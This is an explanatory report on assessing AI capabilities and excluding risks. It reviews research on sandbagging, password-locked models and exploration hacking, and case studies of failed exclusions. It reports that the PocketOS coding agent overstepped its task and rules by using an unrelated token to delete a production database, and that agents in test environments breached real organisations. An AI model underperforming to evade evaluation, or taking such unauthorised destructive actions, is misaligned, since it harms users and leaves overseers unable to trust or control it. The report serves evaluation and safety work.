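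They consider inability arguments practical and potentially strong, but expect them to stop working as models improve. A system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous capabilities. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise predicted that early safety cases would rely on inability, and that later ones would have to argue that nobody would use the capabilities to cause unacceptable harm.

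### What a failed test can rule out

A rule-out evaluation tests for something necessary but not sufficient for the harm. If the model fails, the developer has a reason to exclude the harm, but a pass means only that the developer can't exclude it for that reason.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document for a coding model, explains how the company checks whether a model lacks dangerous cybersecurity capabilities. OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that all of them required three skills: finding advanced flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. It has a test for each skill. A model must do very well on all three tests before OpenAI considers it "High" in cyber capability, the level at which extra safeguards apply, although doing well doesn't prove that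 the model is High.

Human attackers presumably caused these incidents, and they can't try the same thing 100,000 times in a night. An AI system might do severe damage with less consistency than a human attacker needs, because it can make more attempts. The premise that all three skills are necessary is therefore weaker for AI than the incidents suggest.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests. OpenAI had concluded that its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, did not reach High, and later explained that the model wasn't consistent enough. But the two models did equally well on the capture-the-flag exercises, and scored 87% and 90% on CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications. Unless the older model did much worse on the remaining test, OpenAI's conclusion left little of the safety margin that Clymer and colleagues recommend.

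Some flaws in a test matter more than others when a developer wants to rule out a capability. OpenAI's simulated network is easier to attack than a real one because it has no defenders and less clutter, so a model's failure there is more convincing evidence that it lacks the capability. CVE-Bench covers only web applications, so a model could fail it and still be good at attacking operating systems. OpenAI also ran it without giving the model the applications' source code. The applications are open source, so a real attacker could give the model the code. Failing this version of the test is therefore weak evidence that the model couldn't help such an attacker.

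Refusals can also make a model look less capable than it is. On one biology test, a version of GPT-5.2 refused 30% of the questions or gave deliberately limited answers, which lowered its score. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals and deliberately limited answers as successes. A model that answers 50% of the questions correctly and refuses 30% would therefore score 80%. This may overstate what the model knows, but a refusal is evidence of how the model tends to behave rather than what it can do, and users often find ways around refusals.

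### Recovering capabilities that researchers had hidden

An elicitation method is hard to evaluate because nobody knows how much a model could have done with a better one. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by creating models with hidden abilities that the researchers could measure.

Researchers trained a fairly capable model to give its best answer when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. For programming tasks, for example, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to write code as badly as one with 1 billion. The researchers then tried to recover the ability without the password, and compared the result with the model's score with the password.

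Fine-tuning (training an existing model further) worked very well with good examples. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems, a single correct demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information. Training on one subject often recovered performance on others too, even when each subject had a different password to unlock it.

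Demonstrations from a weaker model were less effective. The locked model did better than the weaker model but often stayed well below its real ability, however many demonstrations it received. This is a serious limitation for dangerous capabilities that exceed human skill, because nobody can write good demonstrations of them. Greenblatt and colleagues say this limitation also weakens an evaluation of Claude 3 in which Anthropic fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

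The researchers also tried reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes its own attempts and training reinforces the successful ones. RL needs a way to score answers but no demonstrations. It usually worked if the locked model sometimes succeeded by itself. It did much worse on maths when the locked model was imitating a very weak model, and it failed when the locked model produced random text, because there were no successes to reinforce.

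*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) tested more methods on password-locked models, including prompts with worked examples, training against refusals and fine-tuning on correct answers. Fine-tuning methods were generally the most effective.

Later researchers made the models harder to unlock. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise by the UK AI Security Institute and others in which one team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and a second team had to find those two. The second team had 160 person-hours for prompting, reading transcripts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five correctly and wrongly flagged all three models that were not underperforming on purpose. One of these was a small model that the first team had padded to look larger, so its results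 looked suspiciously poor for its apparent size.

In the next round the second team could train the models, and training on a single correct demonstration exposed one of the underperformers. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly. The other underperformer deliberately did badly in only one exercise, which involved hacking with tools, and the team ran out of time to set up training for such tasks. When the researchers later trained it on one demonstration, its score rose by about 35 percentage points. An evaluator who trains a model only on written questions could therefore miss a capability that appears when the model works as an agent.

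Models that weren't hiding any ability also sometimes improved after training on one demonstration, by about 10 points in some cases, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was hiding anything. This matters much less for a risk assessment than for catching a deceptive model, because the assessor needs to know what the model can do after the training and doesn't need to know why it did badly before.

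Then Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, made models that resisted RL. They trained reasoning models, which write out their thinking before answering, to follow a strategy of doing badly on certain biology or AI research tasks. In a common form of RL, the model makes several attempts at a task, and each attempt's effect on the training depends on:

rᵢ − r̄

rᵢ is the score of attempt i and r̄ is the group's average score. If every attempt fails with the same score, every difference rᵢ − r̄ is zero and the model learns nothing from the scores. A model can therefore prevent RL from reinforcing a successful approach by never trying it. The models in this study kept scoring low on the chosen tasks while performing normally on related ones. Fine-tuning on correct examples quickly recovered the missing ability.

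| Study | How the researchers hid the capability | What recovered it | What failed or did poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) | The model imitated a weaker one unless it saw a password | One to a few hundred good demonstrations; often RL | Poor demonstrations; RL with too few successes |
| Taylor and colleagues (2025) | The same, with innocent models made to look suspicious | One demonstration of the tested task | Prompting; training against refusals |
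| Jang and colleagues (2026) | The model followed a strategy of underperforming | Fine-tuning on correct examples | RL |

A developer that reports that a model failed a test should say whether it fine-tuned the model on correct examples of that kind of task. If it only tried different prompts, the failure is weak evidence that the model can't do the task.

An important limit of these studies is that the researchers created the underperformance themselves. A capability hidden for some other reason might be harder to recover. In a small experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues found that models locked from the start of their training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. Taylor and colleagues warn that models that decide for themselves to underperform could resist efforts to recover the capability in ways that password-locked models don't.

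It isn't known how often ordinary models do this. Jang and colleagues cite evidence that leading models can recognise when someone is evaluating them, which they would need to do to underperform only in tests. In the researchers' own experiments, these models sometimes reasoned explicitly about holding back during training if they knew enough about the training. They did so more often when they picked this information up from their surroundings than when the researchers told them directly. They were less inclined to act on that reasoning. Monitoring also caught the deliberately altered models, at least with these fairly simple strategies.

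### The same model with different software around it

A model can also score badly because of the harness, the software that runs it during a test. The harness gives the model its task, carries out its actions and determines how much of its earlier work it can still see.

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for Astra, OpenAI's newest model, with two harnesses. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other harness preserved Astra's private reasoning between actions and condensed long conversations, using features that OpenAI had designed for its models.

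| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Someone who tested Astra at low effort with the standard harness would have reported a score of 17.5% for a model that can reach 99.9%. Spending more wouldn't necessarily have revealed the mistake, since the 17.5% run cost about $38,000 and the 99.9% run about $19,000. Scores with the standard harness also don't rise steadily with effort, so a tester who tries one effort setting can't safely assume that the others would give similar scores.

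OpenAI had found the same problem two months earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history grew too long. OpenAI has an interest in this result because it sells the interface with the better settings, but ARC Prize's own figures for Astra show an even larger gap.

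ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the standard harness, since it wants to compare models from different companies under the same conditions. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that the scores came from different harnesses. To rule out a dangerous capability, however, a developer needs the harness that gets the most out of the model, even if no other company's model could use it.

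ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test anything dangerous, and its games may depend unusually heavily on memory because the player has to build on earlier discoveries. But tests of dangerous capabilities leave out tools too. OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex a biology test without web browsing so that the model couldn't look up the answers. That is a reasonable way to measure what the model knows, but users can give it internet access, and a model that can search for a missing laboratory step may not need to know it. OpenAI already treated the model as High in biology, so it didn't rely on the low score.

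Greenblatt and colleagues say that their fine-tuning method doesn't estimate how much a model would gain from tools or from software that runs it as an agent. A developer has to test those gains separately.

Suppose the developer of the billing agent's model asked it in an ordinary chat to find flaws in payment software, and it failed. The billing company then gives the model a database query tool, a shared folder and a record of everything it has tried. The earlier test doesn't cover that agent, so the developer would have to repeat it with comparable tools to support an exclusion. Without a new test, the company could claim only that the model can't find these flaws in a chat without tools, which isn't enough to exclude the capability for an agent that has them.

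### Never learned, or only suppressed

A model can score zero on a test because it never learned the skill, because it learned to refuse, or because its developer tried to remove the knowledge (called "unlearning"). A reader can't tell from the score alone which of these happened.

Refusal training changes what a model tends to do, and Greenblatt and colleagues cite several studies in which a small amount of fine-tuning undid this training. They also cite growing evidence that many unlearning techniques only hide a capability, which users can recover with carefully worded prompts. Taylor and colleagues say that shallow unlearning could accidentally teach a model to underperform. Training against refusals could have the same effect if it stops the model from refusing but not from giving deliberately bad answers. This may be one reason not to assume that a model that no longer refuses is doing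 its best.

Clymer and colleagues classify unlearning as a form of control rather than inability, and say that developers would have to keep checking that the model hasn't reacquired the knowledge. The record of an exclusion should also distinguish control from inability. For example, "The model refuses to write attacks on payment software" describes a safeguard, so somebody has to assess how well it works.

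The amount of training needed to recover a skill gives some idea of whether the model already had it. If one worked example of attacking a payment system raises a model's score on new problems from 5% to 60%, the model must have had most of the skill already, because one example can't teach that much. If it takes 50,000 examples, the model may have learned the skill from them. There is no clear line between these cases, and a large gain from one example doesn't always reveal an existing skill. In the exercise by Taylor and colleagues, one demonstration raised most of the models to nearly 100% at noughts and crosses, because the computer opponent always played the same way and the models could repeat the winning moves.

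Whether training restores an old skill or teaches a new one matters most when few people can train the model. If only the developer can fine-tune it and keeps the weights secure, most customers have no way to give it a skill that would take 50,000 expert examples to teach. If anyone can download the model, the developer also has to consider who has those examples. The distinction matters little for an attacker who has them.

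### Treating the capability as present

A developer that can't show that its model lacks a dangerous capability can instead treat the capability as present and apply the safeguards that a dangerous model would need. It then doesn't have to prove that its tests were good enough, because it responds to doubtful results by adding protection.

In February 2026, OpenAI applied its High cyber safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex without definitive evidence that the model had High cyber capability. The model had passed all three rule-out tests, so OpenAI could no longer exclude the possibility. This kind of precaution needs a trigger such as those test results. If imagining a way for a model to be dangerous were enough, the safeguards would apply to every model, since nobody can completely rule out a dangerous capability.

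OpenAI took precautions with Astra before it had stronger evidence of the model's capability. In August it said it couldn't rule out "Critical" capability, the level above High. By September 1, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), further testing had convinced it that Astra was at that level. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Some of the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web programs. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system. If OpenAI had waited for this evidence, it would have spent more than three weeks developing a Critical model under weaker rules.

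The precaution disrupted OpenAI's work, though, while the Critical label was still only a possibility. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was pausing internal work that didn't meet the stricter security requirements and would slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards.

Safeguards can also disrupt customers' work. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including long ones unrelated to security. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review the action and continue, but Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that a task running through OpenAI's programming interface will stop. If the billing agent ran on Astra and the safeguards wrongly stopped one run in 1,000, about 50 customers a year would have a query or refund interrupted.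 That is tolerable, but the same rate could be a serious problem for an agent that repairs hospital computers at night.

The people who defend computer systems may lose the most. Finding a flaw to fix it looks much like finding one to exploit it, so safeguards against attackers also obstruct defenders. OpenAI initially limited Astra's advanced security functions to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later. During that time, everyone else had to look for flaws with weaker tools, while attackers could still use other companies' models.

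The label also becomes harder to interpret, because "High" can mean either that the developer has found the capability or that it couldn't rule it out. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", although the system card made no such definite claim. Someone comparing two High models might think they are equally dangerous when the developer has found the capability in only one of them. A developer can avoid this by publishing the reason for the label with it.

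A precautionary rule might also weaken the incentive to build better tests, because a developer that has already applied the safeguards gains less from learning whether it needed them. But if the safeguards are expensive, the developer has a good commercial reason to prove that a model is harmless. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much the safeguards cost.

The cost of safeguards also affects how much doubt should trigger the rule. As a made-up example, suppose the safeguards cost $20 million in delays and interrupted work, and a model that has the capability would cause $2 billion of harm on average if released without them. If the safeguards prevent all of that harm, they are worth having whenever the chance that the model has the capability is above 1%. Few developers could defend an estimate below 1% for a model that has passed every test meant to rule the capability out.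 For a much weaker model, the chance may be far below 1%, and the safeguards would then cost more than the expected harm they prevent.

A developer that assumes its model has a dangerous capability still has to show that its safeguards work. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra didn't refuse the other 8.5%, so OpenAI also relies on separate monitoring.

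This precaution is fairly easy for the billing company to take. It can't fine-tune a model it only rents, and it has no security experts to write demonstrations. But it can assume that the model is able to find a flaw in the payment software, and limit the agent's account to looking up payments and issuing refunds below a fixed amount. It should then ask a security tester to attack the payment software from that account. The result will depend on the software and the account, both of which the company can inspect and change.

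## Which exclusions have failed in practice, and why?

An exclusion fails when somebody leaves an item out of an assessment as unused, harmless or out of reach, and the item then causes harm. Sometimes people discussed the item and recorded a decision to leave it out. More often, everyone just assumed that some old code or a stored password didn't matter. Investigators can compare a recorded reason with what happened, but they have to piece together an unwritten assumption, often from people who have a reason to defend themselves.

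### Ariane 5: a function that kept running after lift-off

On its first flight, on June 4, 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. The journalist Furniss reported that the explosion also destroyed the four science satellites on board. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a software function that serves no purpose after liftoff.

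Ariane 5 had two inertial reference systems, which measured its orientation and movement. Both ran the same software so that one could take over if the other failed, and nearly all of it came from the previous rocket, Ariane 4. Part of the software aligned each system before launch by working out which way was down and where north was. That calculation makes sense only while the rocket is standing still.

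On Ariane 4, engineers let the alignment function run for 50 seconds after the unit switched to flight mode. If the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, they could then restart it quickly instead of repeating an alignment that took at least 45 minutes. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch procedure and didn't need it, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software. The function therefore ran for about 40 seconds after Ariane 5 lifted off.

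During that time it calculated a number that depended on the rocket's horizontal speed, and converted it to a format that can't hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the number became too large. The standby unit shut down, and the active unit followed a fraction of a second later. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct an error that didn't exist, and the rocket broke up under the strain.

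The developers had foreseen this type of error. They had checked every operation that could cause it and found seven variables at risk. They protected only four, because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80% and believed that the other three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. Partners at several contractual levels agreed to this.

The exclusion was therefore documented, but poorly. The board found no justification for it in the source code, and the project had so much other documentation that the assumption was effectively hidden from outside reviewers. On Ariane 4, the unprotected number could not get too large. But the developers hadn't fully analysed what values it might take after lift-off, so they couldn't have said which features of Ariane 4 kept it small.

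The decision to keep the alignment function also assumed that a useless calculation could do no harm in flight. The board found that the reviewers hadn't realised what might follow from letting the function run. It was "unused" in that nothing needed its results, but a log of what the software did would have shown it running on every flight. An assessor who looks only for items that never run would miss a function like this.

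A sound screening rule would probably have caught the written exclusion. If the exclusion had been recorded as "safe at Ariane 4's speeds", somebody adapting the software for a faster rocket would have had a reason to check. The partners had instead agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification, so a unit could meet it and still fail in flight.

Tests might also have caught the fault. In 1992 the project decided not to use the real units in its full-flight simulations, partly because it considered them fully tested on their own. The board accepted the technical arguments for this decision but thought it was risky to treat the unit as proven because of separate tests or previous use on Ariane 4. It also rejected the project's view that software is correct until shown to be at fault, and recommended assuming the opposite.

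The board acknowledged that the project's reviews had dealt with thousands of potential failures, and that design errors of this kind are hard to find. Its first recommendation was that no software function should run during flight unless it is needed, a rule that can be followed without finding the errors first.

### The same habit in other spacecraft

Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* compares the Ariane 5 failure with four other spacecraft accidents from the late 1990s. In four of the five accidents, the software included unneeded functions or ran functions when they weren't needed.

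A Milstar military satellite ended up in a useless orbit in 1999 because of a filter in its launcher's software. The satellite's manufacturer had worked out that the filter was unnecessary, but left it in for "consistency". An engineer then entered a wrong value for it, and the filter reduced the launcher's measured rate of roll to zero. The launcher lost control of its orientation and used up its fuel trying to correct itself.

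The office in charge had reduced its supervision of this software because it was "mature, stable, and had not experienced problems in the past". Since 1994, it had halved support for monitoring the software's development and testing. This is very close to excluding a permission because a log shows no trouble. There was also a warning on the day of the launch, when the software reported that the launcher wasn't rotating at all. It should have detected the Earth's rotation, but nobody was responsible for checking.

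The Mars Polar Lander's software began running its landing function before it was needed, to avoid a sudden increase in the computer's workload. Starting early exposed the function to signals that it would not have received later. Investigators think the software treated a brief signal from the unfolding legs as contact with the ground and switched off the engines 40 metres up, so the lander hit Mars at 22 metres per second.

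Leveson argues that safe use of software in one environment provides no information about its safety in another. Most of these accidents involved software that did what its designers intended, in conditions where that was dangerous. "No information" seems slightly too strong, because Ariane 4's flights did show that the alignment software worked at Ariane 4's speeds, which would have been useful if the new rocket had flown the same way. But to rely on that record, engineers had to know that horizontal speed mattered, and if they had known that, they could have checked the speed directly.

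Removing unneeded software has its own risks. Developers of the Mars Climate Orbiter, another of the five spacecraft, replaced an equation in some older software without noticing that the equation included a unit conversion. The spacecraft flew too low and was lost. Leveson therefore accepts that Ariane's engineers had good reason to be wary of changing working software, but thinks they should have weighed this against the danger of running a function they didn't need.

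This defence is much weaker for the billing agent's delete permission, because an administrator can withdraw it without rewriting any software and restore it if something stops working.

### Knight Capital: old code that a new setting switched on

Knight Capital, an American trading firm that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, sent millions of unintended orders to the market in 45 minutes on August 1, 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US stock market regulator, the SEC, explains how code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier caused this.

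The code was called Power Peg. It was part of a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. Three changes over nine years made it dangerous:

- In 2003 Knight stopped using Power Peg but left it on its servers, where other software could still call it.
- In 2005 Knight moved the function that counted completed trades and told Power Peg when an order was full. Nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked without it.
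- In July 2012 Knight installed new code that was meant to replace Power Peg. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on, and a technician forgot to install it on one of the eight servers.

When trading opened on August 1, seven servers worked correctly, but the setting started Power Peg on the eighth. Power Peg no longer detected when an order was complete, so it kept sending more orders. It turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades involving more than 397 million shares. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which started Power Peg on those as well. Knight lost more than $460 million. The SEC (2013) announced that the firm would also pay $12 million to settle the charges.

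Knight chose to leave Power Peg in place on the unwritten assumption that unused code would stay off. The order mentions no analysis of whether this was safe. Knight had no written procedure for dealing with unused code, and its regular reviews didn't consider whether it needed one.

Knight had assessed its risks in 2011, when a new regulation required it. The assessment mostly listed Knight's existing controls and confirmed that they worked. It didn't cover what would happen if the order program malfunctioned. A company that starts from a list of its safeguards can easily miss a hazard that has none, which is a good reason to start with what the system can do.

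Knight's nine years without an accident were also weaker evidence than they look. If Power Peg never ran in those roughly 2,250 trading days, then by the rule of three, its chance of running could still have been as high as 0.13% a day, or about once every three years. That bound stopped applying when Knight reused the setting, because the new code made Power Peg far more likely to start.

The SEC identified several simple checks that could have prevented the loss, including a review by a second technician, who could have noticed the missed server. From about 8:01 that morning until the market opened, Knight's systems also sent staff 97 emails that referred to the unused function in an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Staff generally didn't read these messages when they arrived.

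These checks concern installation and monitoring, but a screening rule could have prevented the accident years earlier. Under aviation's rule for deactivated code, Knight would have had to prove in 2003 that nothing could start Power Peg by accident, which it couldn't have done because the code was still callable. If a rule had required a new test after any nearby change, Knight could have found the missing counter in 2005.

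Knight had also had a smaller warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but didn't look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. One failed assumption is a reason to check others of the same kind, especially unwritten ones.

### PocketOS: a token meant for managing domains

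On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, which sells software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (Crane) gives the founder's account. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab) gives the account of Railway, the company that stored the data.

They largely agree about what happened. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6 through the coding tool Cursor, was working in a staging environment, a separate version of the system for trying out changes. It ran into a credential problem and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It found an access token in a file unrelated to its task and used it to send Railway a delete command. Railway's system accepted this without requiring confirmation,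 and the volume turned out to contain live customer data. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He says that he didn't know it could also delete storage, that Railway didn't warn him, and that he would never have stored the token if he had known. PocketOS had therefore assumed that the token couldn't delete storage, rather than deciding that the risk was acceptable.

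The two accounts differ on whether a safer token was available. Crane says that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited to particular operations or environments, so every token had full access. Abdelwahab says that Railway offered tokens limited to one workspace or project, and that PocketOS's token had the widest access available. He accepts that Railway's set-up process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest option gave the token more access than it needed.

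Both could be partly right. A token limited to one project could have protected Crane's other projects, and Abdelwahab says such a token could also be limited to one environment. But neither limit would restrict the token to managing domains, which is all Crane thought his token could do.

PocketOS also assumed that its backups would survive. Railway had documented that wiping a volume deletes its backups, but Crane thought the warning was buried. The most recent backup he could find was three months old. On the Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from businesses that no longer had their bookings, and PocketOS helped those businesses reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

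Railway keeps separate backups for disasters such as hardware failure, and Abdelwahab reports that it recovered the database. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* says that Crane later confirmed this. The lasting damage was therefore much smaller than Crane's original post suggests, although the post describes more than 30 hours in which Railway couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. Backups that a company doesn't know about and hasn't tried to restore don't justify excluding deletion as "too minor".

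PocketOS's instructions to the agent didn't prevent the deletion either. Crane says the project's rules told the agent not to run destructive commands unless a user asked. When he asked the agent to explain the deletion, it wrote that it had guessed only the staging environment would be affected. That explanation may be inaccurate, because a model writes such explanations afterwards and may simply produce a plausible one. But the deletion itself shows that the written rules were not an enforced control.

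An inventory of effective permissions would probably have caught the problem. PocketOS would have needed to search the files the agent could read, find the token and check what it allowed. If Railway's website didn't make the token's permissions clear, a developer could have created an empty volume and tried to delete it with the token. Looking only at the agent's official tools would not have helped, because the agent didn't use them for the deletion.

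Railway has since changed its system so that deletions made through its programming interface take 48 hours to become permanent, as deletions on its website already did (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026). This is strong protection against losing a whole database, because somebody would almost certainly notice within two days. It is weaker protection for data that people rarely look at, such as an archive of old invoices.

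Abdelwahab also recommends connecting agents through Railway's MCP server, and claims that an agent can't "go rogue" there because the server offers only a fixed set of tools. This is too optimistic, because an agent can find a token and contact Railway directly, as the one at PocketOS did. The server's more useful feature is that it leaves no token on the user's computer, but this helps only if no older token remains there.

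### Google API keys that gained access to Gemini

PocketOS was wrong about its token from the start, but a company's correct assessment of a credential can also become wrong later, even if the company never changes the credential. In 2026 Truffle Security, a company that searches for exposed credentials, found that Google API keys that developers had long treated as public had gained access to Gemini, Google's AI service. An API key is a string that a program sends with its requests to identify which account the service should use.

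Suppose the billing company put such a key on its website in 2019 to display a map of its office. Any visitor could copy the key but could do little with it except request more maps, so a risk assessment could reasonably have described it as harmless. If the same key later works for Gemini, a stranger can copy it and use an expensive AI service on the company's account. The website hasn't changed, and an inventory from 2019 would still list the key as harmless.

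This resembles Ariane 5, where an assumption was correct until circumstances changed. But Ariane's partners knew they were building a faster rocket, while a company that relies on a supplier's key may not hear that the supplier has added a service. Recording the condition "works only for maps" would help if somebody checked it regularly. It would be better to limit the key to the map service when creating it, because the exclusion would then depend on a control and not on what the supplier offers.

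### Test environments with a way out

When AI developers have a model attack practice systems, they can leave damage to real organisations out of the risk assessment only if the model can't reach those organisations. In 2026, models at both Anthropic and OpenAI turned out to be able to reach them.

Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, some dating back to April. The models were doing what the evaluations were designed to test, but against the wrong targets. The problem was that the models could reach these organisations at all, not that Anthropic had misjudged how likely its models were to attack them.

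Agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Two boundaries had failed, because the agents could reach both each other and a real company. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI worked out four days later that its agents were probably responsible.

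OpenAI underestimated the model and so didn't monitor it, which made the weak boundary more serious. If people think a model is too weak to escape, they may not watch for an escape, and the lack of alarms then seems to confirm that the boundary works.

Before the evaluation begins, a developer can test such a boundary by trying to contact a machine it owns outside the test environment from inside it, and by checking whether one agent can see another's files. If either attempt succeeds, the developer can't use the model's isolation as a reason to exclude real-world damage. If both fail, that is good evidence only for the routes tested, so the developer still needs to monitor outgoing connections during the evaluation. The test also has to cover the exact set-up that the agents will use, because one wrong setting can open a route that was previously closed.

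The billing company could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. Suppose it breaks some of the agent's tools in a test copy of its system to see whether the agent deletes anything. If the developers copied the customer database but left the live payment token in place, the agent could issue thousands of real refunds during a test everyone believed was harmless. Before starting, the developers should try a one-cent refund in the copy and check that no money leaves the company's account.

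### Four causes of failure

These incidents have four main causes. In some, the inventory was wrong because people didn't know what an item was or what it allowed. In others, an assumption was correct until the context changed, something reactivated a dormant item, or people relied on a boundary they hadn't tested.

The causes often occur together. A reused setting turned Knight's old code back on, but the firm also had an inaccurate inventory, believing that all eight servers had the new code. PocketOS had no accurate inventory that included the token, and no reliable boundary around its staging environment. Fixing only the most obvious cause may leave the others in place.

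At Ariane, Knight and PocketOS, people were mistaken about what their software or credentials could do; they hadn't miscalculated a probability. A more precise estimate of likelihood would still have described the wrong system. This fits the argument by Ord and colleagues that, when a risk estimate is very low, a mistake in the reasoning behind it often matters more than the number.

Ariane 5 is the only one of the six incidents that clearly involved a documented exclusion. This doesn't show that written exclusions are safer, because companies may write down very few of them or may not publish the records when one fails.

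The six incidents also can't show how often exclusions fail. They became public because something went wrong, and nobody reports the exclusions that caused no trouble. Without knowing the total, we can't tell whether six failures is a rate of 10% (out of 60 exclusions) or one in a million (out of 6 million). Failures that caused little damage are probably missing too, so the mix of causes may be misleading. A company could measure its own rate by recording every exclusion with its reason and checking later how many of the reasons were still true.

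| Incident | What people assumed | What broke the assumption | Main cause | What could have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5, 1996 | A number in the alignment software would stay small enough | The new rocket gained horizontal speed faster | Changed context | Comparing the reason for the exclusion with the new flight path |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Code that nobody used would stay off | New code reused its setting, and a technician missed one server | Reactivation | Requiring proof that nothing could start the old code |
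| PocketOS, 2026 | A token could only manage domains | The token could also delete storage | Wrong inventory | Finding every credential within the agent's reach and testing what it allows |
| Google API keys, 2026 | Public keys were harmless | The keys gained access to Gemini | Changed context | Limiting each key to one service, or regularly checking what it can access |
| Anthropic's evaluations, 2026 | Models under test couldn't reach real organisations | Anthropic had misconfigured the evaluations | Untested boundary | Trying to get out of the test environment before each evaluation |
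| OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026 | Agents under test were isolated, and the model didn't need monitoring | The agents worked together and broke into a real company | Untested boundary | Testing the isolation, and monitoring the model even if it seemed weak |

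## When should unused access be removed, and when must an exclusion be reopened?

A developer who finds that an agent has never used a permission can withdraw it, block it with a control outside the model, or leave it enabled and exclude it from the risk assessment. Withdrawing it is usually best, because then nobody has to predict what the model will do. Knight Capital could have avoided its loss by deleting its unused Power Peg code in 2003. But people may need some unused access later, and an exclusion that is correct today can be wrong after the next model update.

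### Remove, block or exclude

To remove an operation, the developer has to revoke permission for it on every credential the agent holds or can find. Someone can then confirm the removal by trying the operation with each credential and checking that the system blocks it.

Blocking suits an operation that the agent needs only in some cases, such as issuing refunds below a fixed amount. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* describes a gateway between the agent and its tools that refuses every call unless a written policy allows it. Refusing by default is safer than listing forbidden calls, because the list won't include tools that somebody connects later. A block can still fail if the agent finds a route around the gateway or an administrator loosens the policy.

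A company can reasonably leave an unused operation enabled and exclude it from the risk assessment if its use would do little harm. Suppose one of the billing agent's 31 unused operations reads the official sales tax rates, which anyone can look up. An attacker would gain nothing from it, alone or in combination with other tools, so the company can record it as too minor to assess, which it couldn't do for an operation that deletes customer records.

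### Official rules start from need

Security rules mostly favour removing unused access. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security controls, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53). Its control AC-6, as reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, requires least privilege for users and for "processes acting on behalf of users", which include agents. CM-7, the control on "least functionality", requires organisations to configure systems to provide only essential capabilities.

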